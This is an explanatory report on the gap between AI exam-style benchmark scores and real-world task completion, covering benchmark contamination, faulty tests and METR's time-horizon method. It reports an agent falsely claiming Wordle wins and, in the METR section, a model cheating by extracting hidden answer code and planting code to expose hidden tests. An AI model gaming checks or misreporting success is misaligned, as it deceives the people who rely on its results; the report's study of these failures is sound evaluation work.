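# Analytical and operational competence in AI, and what it would take for an AI to act indistinguishably from a person

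## What is the difference between analytical and operational competence?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that work with language now match or beat human experts on many written exams, in subjects from chemistry to law. They are less dependable when asked to complete a piece of work. People who have one of these abilities tend to have the other, so the two are easy to confuse. An example from a purchasing department shows the difference.

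A bicycle maker has ordered 400 wheel hubs, and they are five days late. The contract allows the buyer to claim a penalty of 1% of the price per day and to cancel after ten days. Someone describes the situation to an AI model and asks what the buyer should do. A good answer would be to write to the supplier, ask for a firm delivery date, claim the penalty and keep the option to cancel. Anyone who has the contract can grade that answer in a minute or two.

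Now someone tells an AI agent to sort out the late hubs. It has to find the current contract on a shared drive that also holds an outdated version. It writes to the supplier, who replies two days later with a dispatch date for a different order number, and the agent has to notice the mismatch. The assembly line will run out of hubs on Friday. Another supplier has 250 in stock at a higher price, but if the agent buys them, it must also reduce the original order so the company doesn't pay for hubs twice. The replacements cost £6,200 and the agent may commit only £5,000 without approval, so it has to stop and ask a manager.

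The job includes answering the question, but it also involves much more. Nobody has stated the problem in full, so the agent must discover that the order number is wrong before it can do anything about it. The steps depend on one another, so a letter that cites the old contract weakens every letter after it. Circumstances change while the agent waits, and it may learn of a mistake days later or never. Other people are involved, and they make mistakes and have their own interests. The agent's actions also have consequences, since a purchase order, unlike advice, binds the company.

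In this report, *analytical competence* means the ability to answer a fully stated question whose answer someone can check. *Operational competence* means the ability to bring about a wanted result in a changing setting, over many steps, with incomplete instructions and within one's authority. Neither term is standard or has an agreed measure, but writers draw the distinction under several names. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, contrasts "well-scoped" tasks with projects that last several days. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes tests of cognitive ability from "end-to-end" evaluations of the work a system will actually do. Fortune (2026) separates "conceptualization" from "execution", though its subject is people who use AI to help them write.

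The boundary between analytical and operational competence is blurry. A long programming task has a checkable result but also takes many steps. An agent can also get the hub order wrong just by misreading a clause, which is an analytical failure.

### Models, agents, harnesses and benchmarks

These systems are built on *language models*. A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical weights and a design partly inspired by the brain's neurons. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes how it is trained in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review. The network receives text with the last word missing, such as "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", and computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary. A separate program then adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more probable. After repeating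 this across a vast number of web pages and books, the network can produce fluent text. Further training teaches it to hold a conversation, follow instructions and work through hard problems. One technique rewards the model for correct answers to maths or coding problems.

A model alone produces only output. An *agent* is a language model that acts in steps, using tools such as a browser, a command line or an email account, and receives the result of each step before taking the next. The software that makes this possible is called the *harness*, or "scaffolding" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It passes the model's instructions to the tools, returns the results, manages what the model can still refer back to and determines when the run ends. The agent that chases the hubs could therefore be the same model that gave the advice, connected to a mailbox and an ordering system.

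This makes it hard to decide what a test score measures. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, because developers often do not disclose its parts and the parts may not be separable. They acknowledge that the intelligence ascribed to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. The well-known benchmark GSM-8K, for example, consists of more than eight thousand primary-school maths problems. Benchmarks like this almost inevitably measure analytical competence, because questions with known answers are the easiest to score.

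In *Putting AI agents through their paces on general tasks* (2025), Fernando Perez-Cruz and Hyun Song Shin, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, came close to keeping the puzzle the same while adding the work of operating a computer. They used 63 daily puzzles, from November 2024 to January 2025, from Wordle, a newspaper game in which the player has six attempts to guess a five-letter word and coloured tiles show which letters are right. Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 34 of them in a chat window, with a screenshot of the board as feedback. A version of Claude that controlled the browser itself solved 17, and it reported a win in 42 of the 46 games it failed to solve. Sometimes it had typed a word that the game rejected, failed to delete it, and kept entering guesses that never registered.

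The comparison is imperfect because the chat version had more detailed instructions and a larger, tidier picture. It also claimed 16 false wins. Both systems are long out of date, so the numbers don't describe current ones, but they show how a model can lose points on a word puzzle for reasons that have little to do with its verbal ability.

### Ryle and Sternberg

Related distinctions are much older than language models. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), and again in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He argued against the idea that acting intelligently means consulting a rule and then applying it. Consulting a rule is itself something a person can do well or stupidly, and if doing it well required consulting another rule, nobody would ever get started. He also imagined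 a chess player who memorizes every maxim a strong player can teach him and can recite them on demand, but still plays badly.

Ryle's distinction does not quite match the one between analytical and operational competence. Solving an unfamiliar equation also takes know-how, so a model that does this has more than a stock of facts. A narrower point does carry over, which is that a correct account of how to do something does not guarantee doing it. Burnell and colleagues mention some psychological support for this, since people's learning of a skill through practice can be separate from their learning of facts.

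The American psychologist Robert Sternberg drew a similar distinction, between analytical and practical ability, in the theory of intelligence he set out in *Beyond IQ* (1985) and developed in later work. In *Practical Intelligence in Real-World Pursuits* (1985), Richard Wagner and Sternberg contrasted academic problems with those people face at work. An academic problem comes already formulated, with all the information needed to solve it, and usually has one right answer. At work, people often have to find the problem first, and it may have several solutions, each flawed. Linda Gottfredson argued in *Dissecting Practical Intelligence Theory* (2003) that the evidence did not show practical intelligence to be a separate intelligence, and that general intelligence remained the better predictor of success at work.

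### From exam results to work

If exams and jobs draw on the same general ability, exam results should help predict how well someone will work, and they do. In 1998, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter reviewed 85 years of personnel research and estimated the correlation between tests of general mental ability and job performance at 0.51, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues revised the statistical corrections and estimated it at 0.31, which is moderate but still useful to employers.

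Exam marks help predict how well a person will do a job largely because of abilities the exam does not measure. An employer who hires a graduate with good marks in contract law also gets somebody who remembers yesterday's telephone call, notices when a letter is about the wrong order and feels uneasy about exceeding a spending limit. Examiners leave these abilities out because nearly every candidate has them. A machine can earn a higher mark while lacking any of them, and an employer could not tell this from the mark. Tests for people also rely on the assumption, as Mitchell points out in The Yale Review, that the candidate has not memorised large portions of the internet.

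Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper against giving human tests to AI, put the difficulty formally. The makers of a psychological test calibrate it on a defined population. In the simplest measurement model, a candidate's score on question *i* is

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

Here ξ is the trait that the test should measure, λ<sub>i</sub> is how strongly the answer depends on that trait, α<sub>i</sub> is a constant for the question and ε<sub>i</sub> is noise. Comparing two populations requires *measurement invariance*, which means that candidates with the same ξ must have the same distribution of scores, whichever population they come from. If a language model reaches its answers by a different route, its λ<sub>i</sub> may differ from a person's, or it may not have the trait at all. Equal scores are then not evidence of equal traits. Sühr and colleagues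 compare testing language models this way to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though there is no heartbeat to measure.

Exam scores are still useful evidence. A model that solves 90 of 100 contract problems can solve contract problems of that sort, however it does so. But the score alone doesn't establish that the model can do everything else a person with that score could do. That inference needs separate evidence of what psychologists call *criterion validity*, which is the extent to which scores rise and fall with some outside measure of the ability, such as the share of late orders that a buyer puts right. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists this among the conditions for an instrument to measure what it claims to, and describes the whole subject as neglected in AI evaluation. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that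 plans badly to struggle with long tasks, which seems reasonable, but they too say that researchers have yet to demonstrate such links.

### What "human-level" can mean

"Human-level AI" can be defined in several ways, and a system can meet one definition but fail another. The goal is usually called *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which loosely means a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. *Position*, a 2023 paper on levels of AGI by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, reviews nine definitions. They range from the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation, to an almost purely operational test proposed by the entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1,000,000 within months.

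Rating a system's competence requires choosing whom to compare it with. Morris and colleagues use adults who already have the skill in question, so for writing English they count only people who are literate and fluent in it. A "competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of that group, an "expert" one the 90th and an "exceptional" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The choice makes a large difference, since a model that drafts contracts as well as the median commercial lawyer would rank near the top of this general sample.

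Another choice is how many tasks the system must master. Morris and colleagues require the stated level on "most" non-physical tasks and decline to fix a percentage. On that basis, they rated the leading chatbots of September 2023 as only "emerging" AGI, the lowest level above no AI at all, though they judged them "competent" at short essays and simple code. In 2025, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the scheme for classing systems only as narrow or general. They proposed five levels of generality instead, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts.

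*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a more numerical approach. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. It scores ten abilities from a standard psychological theory of human abilities, including mathematics, reasoning, working memory and speed, each worth 10% of the total. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, 7 of 10 points for reasoning, and none for storing new long-term memories. The project page still listed only these two models in August 2026, so the totals do not describe current systems.

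Adding up the points lets strength in one area offset failure in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to this and replaces the ordinary average with a range of stricter ones. A geometric mean, for instance, multiplies the scores together before taking the root, so one zero brings the result to zero. Across the whole range, GPT-5 scores about 24%. Hendrycks and colleagues had already warned that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full profile. They also say that their score does not directly predict automation, so even a system at 100% would have to show that it could get the hubs delivered.

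Operational competence also depends on how often a system succeeds. A person who is good at a job does it well on most days, but Burnell and colleagues note that an AI system can give very different results when it repeats the same task, especially when the task has many steps. An agent that handles 95% of orders correctly would get an excellent test score, but in a department with 2,000 orders a year it would make 100 mistakes.

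An agent's competence doesn't determine how much freedom it should have. Morris and colleagues treat autonomy as a separate scale, from no AI to a fully autonomous agent, and stress that greater capability permits more autonomy but doesn't require it. In the purchasing example, the company sets the £5,000 limit, and keeping to it is part of the agent's competence.

### Jagged ability

Writers on AI call a profile like GPT-5's *jagged*, meaning very strong at some tasks and surprisingly weak at others, often similar ones. Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review gives an example from researchers at Apple. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The model must work out how many he has. The size doesn't matter and the answer is 190, yet every model the researchers tried did substantially worse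 on problems with such irrelevant details than on the originals. In people, skill at one kind of problem is a fair sign of skill at similar ones, but Mitchell argues that this does not hold for AI.

Developers can patch any single failure of this kind, as *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) concedes about its own example, in which a model repeatedly proposed invalid chess positions. The paper focuses on the model's failure to check its proposals, which it could have done by writing code with the chess library it had loaded. People often compensate for their weak spots, as when a student who procrastinates works harder after a bad mark. The paper presumes that the lack of such abilities, including the ability to monitor one's own performance, is part of what holds back the move from chatbot to agent. This is a hypothesis, but the false victories in the Wordle games are consistent with it.

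*From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists as an open question whether jaggedness is a fundamental property of AI or an artifact of comparison with people. It may be partly an artifact, because on a scale of human percentiles the median person's profile is flat by definition, and almost anything built differently will look uneven. This is one way to understand Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find easy is often hard to build into machines.

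For someone who assigns work, the answer matters less than it might seem, because companies have arranged their work around human strengths and weaknesses. A manager who knows that a new clerk is careless with figures checks the figures. If an agent's weaknesses follow no familiar pattern, the manager must either check everything or learn the pattern from the agent's mistakes.

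## What do high scores on exam-style benchmarks show?

Much of the evidence that AI has caught up with human experts comes from benchmarks that resemble exams, with complete questions and known answers. The best models now score 95% or more on some tests where the leading models of mid-2025 scored below 10%. How much these scores show depends on what the questions require, whether the questions are sound, and what the models' training data contained.

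### Four benchmarks

*GPQA Diamond* consists of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each has four options, so guessing earns 25%. The questions come from a larger set of 448 that specialists wrote to be hard to answer with a web search. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts who had or were working towards a doctorate in the subject scored 65% on the larger set. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, despite having web access and spending more than half an hour per question on average. These figures don't apply to the Diamond subset, because its compilers kept only questions that both expert checkers had got right and most non-experts had got wrong.

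Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of models, gives no credit unless the reply contains "Answer:" and a letter, so a model that formats its answers poorly can score below chance. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out in late 2023. LLM Reference, a site that collects results, lists 96.4% as the highest score, from Epoch's test of Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026.

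*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. About a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest need a short, exact answer. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports, and another is which syllables in a Hebrew psalm verse are closed. A second AI model compares each reply with the official answer and can accept a decimal in place of a fraction.

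The organisers rejected questions that leading models could already answer, so scores were bound to start low. OpenAI's o1 got 8.0% in January 2025. By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), which puts human experts at about 90% in their own fields. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, reports a top score of 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 57.2% for Astra. Both models could use tools, so their scores are not directly comparable with the early ones.

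*FrontierMath Tier 4* is a set of research-level mathematics problems, the hardest of which would take a specialist days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model can run code while it works, then submits a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number, and gets one point or none for each problem. At the launch in July 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini had the best score, with three of the 48 problems solved (6.25%), according to Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a prediction-market question from that day. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems. Two of those are public and aren't scored, so Astra solved 40 of 41.

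*ARC-AGI-2* (François Chollet and colleagues, 2025) consists of puzzles that require no specialist knowledge. Each puzzle contains a few pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill each closed shape with the colour of its nearest neighbour. The solver must then apply the rule to a new grid, getting every cell correct within two attempts. The designers kept only puzzles that at least two human participants had solved within two attempts. The best models scored 3.0% in May 2025, and OpenAI reports 95.0% for Astra.

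### What the scores establish

These scores reflect real abilities. Epoch AI keeps almost all the FrontierMath problems private, so a model can't look up their answers. Most of the GPQA scores that developers reported for models released between 2023 and 2025 also agreed closely with Epoch's own measurements.

Open mathematical problems are useful evidence because they have no known answer to memorise. With Astra, OpenAI published two new results about prime numbers. For more than a decade, the best known result was that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240, and OpenAI says that Astra helped to lower it to 186. The other result improves a term in a bound on unusually large gaps, which had stood for more than 80 years. OpenAI released both proofs, so mathematicians can check them, but "helped" doesn't specify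 how much people contributed.

Google DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI, also acknowledges this kind of progress. Its paper *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The paper describes the work as formally verified, meaning that a program has checked each step of the proof's logic.

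The best models can therefore solve very difficult problems when somebody has stated them precisely, including a few that nobody had solved before. Phan and colleagues write that a high score on their exam would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions, but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research autonomously.

A high average can also hide occasional failures on easy questions. Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models 544 questions that people find simple, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to answer all four questions in a related set correctly. Chance alone explains much of that drop, since four independent answers, each with a 97% chance of being right, will all be right 89% of the time. But the same arithmetic applies to a job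 like chasing the late wheel hubs, which contains dozens of easy steps.

### Contamination and faulty questions

A score can overstate a model's ability if its training data included the questions or answers, which researchers call *contamination*, or understate that ability if the marking is wrong. SWE-bench Verified, which was for a time a standard programming test, had both problems. It is closer to ordinary work than the four benchmarks above because the model has to change working software, but a program still marks the result.

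Each of its 500 tasks is based on a real problem that somebody reported in an open-source project and a programmer then fixed. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own fix. Hidden tests then run on the new code. Some failed on the old code and should now pass, while others check that nothing else has broken. The model gets credit only if every test passes. OpenAI put the set together in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate tasks.

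By February 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

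The most common fault was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one task, the tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name failed. Other tests covered work the model hadn't been asked to do. In one case, a programmer had fixed three bugs together and the tests checked all three, but the description given to the model mentioned only one.

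The 59.4% covers only tasks that o3 found hard, so it does not apply to the whole benchmark. Even so, 82 faulty tasks are 16% of the 500. A model that fixed everything it could reasonably be expected to fix, but could not guess the hidden requirements, would score about 84%. To score much higher, it would need luck or some knowledge of the original solutions.

The audit found such knowledge. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One depended on a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly require, and in its written reasoning the model recalled the parameter from a release of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task. GPT-5.2 reproduced one original fix exactly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited details of another fix when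 given little more than the task's identification number. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited these tasks too and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then inspected the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and this review counted 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the total. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of all the tasks are broken.

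Some of these faults made good solutions fail, as before, but others let incomplete solutions pass, so the true pass rate could be higher or lower than the reported one. If models passed 80.3% of the tasks and about 30% were broken, at least a tenth of the tasks were broken but still counted as solved. OpenAI is not a neutral auditor, since its own models compete on these tests. But its evidence from SWE-bench Verified is easy to check because it published the examples, including ones that count against its own model.

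FrontierMath also contained many errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of them. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7. Scores from before and after the June release come from different versions of the test, and the older scores may be too low because a model got no credit for a right answer when the official answer was wrong.

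Contamination is a worry here too, because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% of Tier 4, including 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the withheld ones. Leaked answers would produce the opposite pattern, although the gap could be due to chance. Astra missed only one problem on the corrected set, so it missed at most one that Epoch had withheld, which makes leaked answers an unlikely explanation for its score.

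Fresh questions offer another check. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. In OpenAI's tests, Astra scored 100% on the standard version and 39.0% on vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5% and 5.5%. The newer vulnerabilities may be harder, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the drop is due to contamination. Astra was ahead on both versions, which suggests that the comparison between the models is more trustworthy than the perfect score.

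### Questions that are easy to mark

A benchmark can be free of errors and leaks and still cover only a narrow part of a subject. Phan and colleagues barred open-ended questions because an automatic marker could not score them reliably. FrontierMath gives a point for the right final answer, but mathematicians spend much of their time finding proofs and deciding which problems are worth working on.

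Psychologists would call this a problem of *construct validity*, the extent to which a test measures the ability that people take it to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). A model that answers the hummingbird question correctly probably knows something about hummingbird anatomy, and the question is a fine test of that. But a high score on a thousand such questions would measure something narrower than "expertise in biology", because biologists also choose what to investigate, design studies and notice when a sample has gone bad, and the questions don't test those skills.

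Training makes the problem worse, because developers reward models for correct answers on the same kinds of maths and coding problems that make convenient benchmarks. This is legitimate, like a student working through past papers, and it can teach skills that are useful elsewhere. But it may also improve exam performance faster than other abilities, and exam scores would then be a poorer guide to those abilities.

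Models seem to know some benchmark formats well. The ARC Prize Foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2 by giving it the grids as numbers, without saying which colour each number stood for. The model's reasoning still used the benchmark's usual colours, the foundation reported in its analysis of the 2025 competition. The model had probably trained on many similar puzzles, though this doesn't mean it had seen the private ones. Scores also depend on the harness, the software around a model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to ARC-AGI-2.

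Some testers already rely less on exam-style benchmarks. The company Artificial Analysis publishes a widely used index of model ability, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists GPQA Diamond and the original Humanity's Last Exam as "legacy" tests. The index still includes 1,000 questions selected from Humanity's Last Exam, but tasks in which the model uses tools carry 70% of the weight.

### Is there a general factor?

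A good defense of exam scores against these objections is that scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, much as people who do well on one mental test usually do well on others. If a single underlying ability explains most of this pattern, a flaw in one benchmark matters less, because the other benchmarks are unlikely to share it.

The Epoch Capabilities Index rests on this idea. Anson Ho and colleagues describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They model the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

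$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here C<sub>m</sub> is the model's general capability, D<sub>b</sub> is the benchmark's difficulty, and α<sub>b</sub> determines how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. An old model can then be compared with a new one even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on. Epoch sets the scale so that GPT-5's capability is 150.

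A general factor can also help to predict results on new kinds of task. In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto predicted quite accurately how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, using standard benchmarks, most of them ordinary question sets, and the agent results of weaker models. Exam scores evidently contain some information about operational competence. But the agent tasks were short and easy to mark, such as retrieving something from a database, so the study provides little evidence about jobs that last for days.

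General capability doesn't explain all the differences between models' benchmark scores. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of Epoch found a second pattern, which separated models that were relatively good at agent tasks from models that were relatively good at mathematics and vision. He named it after Anthropic's Claude models, which tended to be in the first group.

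OpenAI's September table contains a similar split between two of those Claude models. Claude Fable 5 beats Claude Opus 5 on FrontierMath Tier 4, by 87.8% to 73.2%. Opus 5 wins by 26.9% to 17.4% on AutomationBench, which tests models on workflows in online business software. Anyone who had chosen between them by their math scores would have picked the worse one for office work, though two models from one company are a tiny sample.

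Even a perfect correlation would only rank the models correctly, without showing that the best one was good enough for the job. Astra has the highest score in the table on both tests, but that means 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and only 41.4% on AutomationBench. An index built from benchmarks also covers only what the benchmarks contain, and very few of them include problems like a supplier replying two days late about the wrong order.

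## How long a task can an AI agent finish, and how reliably?

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit institute in Berkeley, has a benchmark based on task length. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, has agents attempt the same tasks, and calculates how quickly the agents' success rate falls as the tasks get longer. An agent's *time horizon* is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%.

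The term "time horizon" misleads people because a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent can run. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method. METR's current version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The longest would take a person about 30 hours. Each task comes with full instructions and a program that scores the result. Each must also be a single, coherent piece of work, so a thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task.

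METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. If three people take one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long.

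Next, an agent attempts each task about six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes, α reflects the agent's ability, and β determines how steeply success falls with length. Because the formula uses the logarithm of *t*, going from five minutes to ten minutes has the same effect in the formula as going from five hours to ten hours. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%. When β is small, the curve is shallow and the two horizons are far apart.

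The human times are one weak point. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much such uncertainty affects the horizons in a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person's speed and another's would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

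Equal jumps on METR's chart don't always represent equal progress, either. When Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the shape of the curve, they found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### From minutes to hours

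The table shows METR's 50% horizons for some of the leading models of their time.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
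| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first four rows use the figures METR (2026) published in January with Time Horizon 1.1. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that stops a fitted curve from following random noise too closely. The correction lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, so the January figures for the newer models are probably somewhat high.

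In May, METR reported a 50% point of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. To locate an agent's 50% point, METR needs tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks that it completes, and it was running out of tasks that agents fail. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was already imprecise, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Timothy Lee quotes METR's David Rein in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026): "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". Human timings are also weakest for the longest tasks. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that it rated at eight hours or more.

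Estimates of how fast horizons are growing depend on the starting date. In January, METR estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Over a year, the horizon would grow about 3.6-fold at the first rate, 7-fold at the second and 17-fold at the third. The estimates also depend on the tasks used. For the period since 2023, the older task set gave a doubling time of 165 days instead of 131.

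The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the horizon estimates themselves. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried, because an error that affects all the human times equally shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. Growth has been rapid on any of these estimates, and it has surprised people who study it closely. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

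When METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it planted code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR (2026) normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a much wider interval, from 13 to 11,400 hours, because it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

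METR considers none of these figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. For someone who wants to delegate work, 11.3 hours is the most relevant of the three, since an agent that breaks the rules of a task has not done what the person asked. But that figure may understate what the model could do within the rules, because METR can't tell how the attempts in which it broke them would otherwise have ended.

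### How errors accumulate

Even rare errors accumulate over the many steps of a long task. Suppose a job has 100 steps, the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and any error ruins the job. If errors are independent, the agent has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of finishing. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 90%. That improvement would add less than one percentage point to an exam score, but it more than doubles the agent's chance of finishing the job.

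The philosopher Toby Ord applied this reasoning to METR's results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. Success then declines like the amount of a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon, *T*<sub>50</sub>, is the half-life:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

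An agent with a one-hour half-life would complete half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Whatever an agent's half-life, its 80% horizon would be 0.32 times its 50% horizon.

Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both failed on short tasks much more often than a constant failure rate would allow. On METR's original set of tasks, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes. At a constant failure rate, its 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes. The gap was even wider in the first figures for Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours. Ord's formula gives an 80% horizon of 4 hours and 40 minutes, but the reported figure was 63 minutes.

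Ord has since given up the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, from February 2026, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that uses a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

$$S(t) = e^{-(\lambda t)^k}$$

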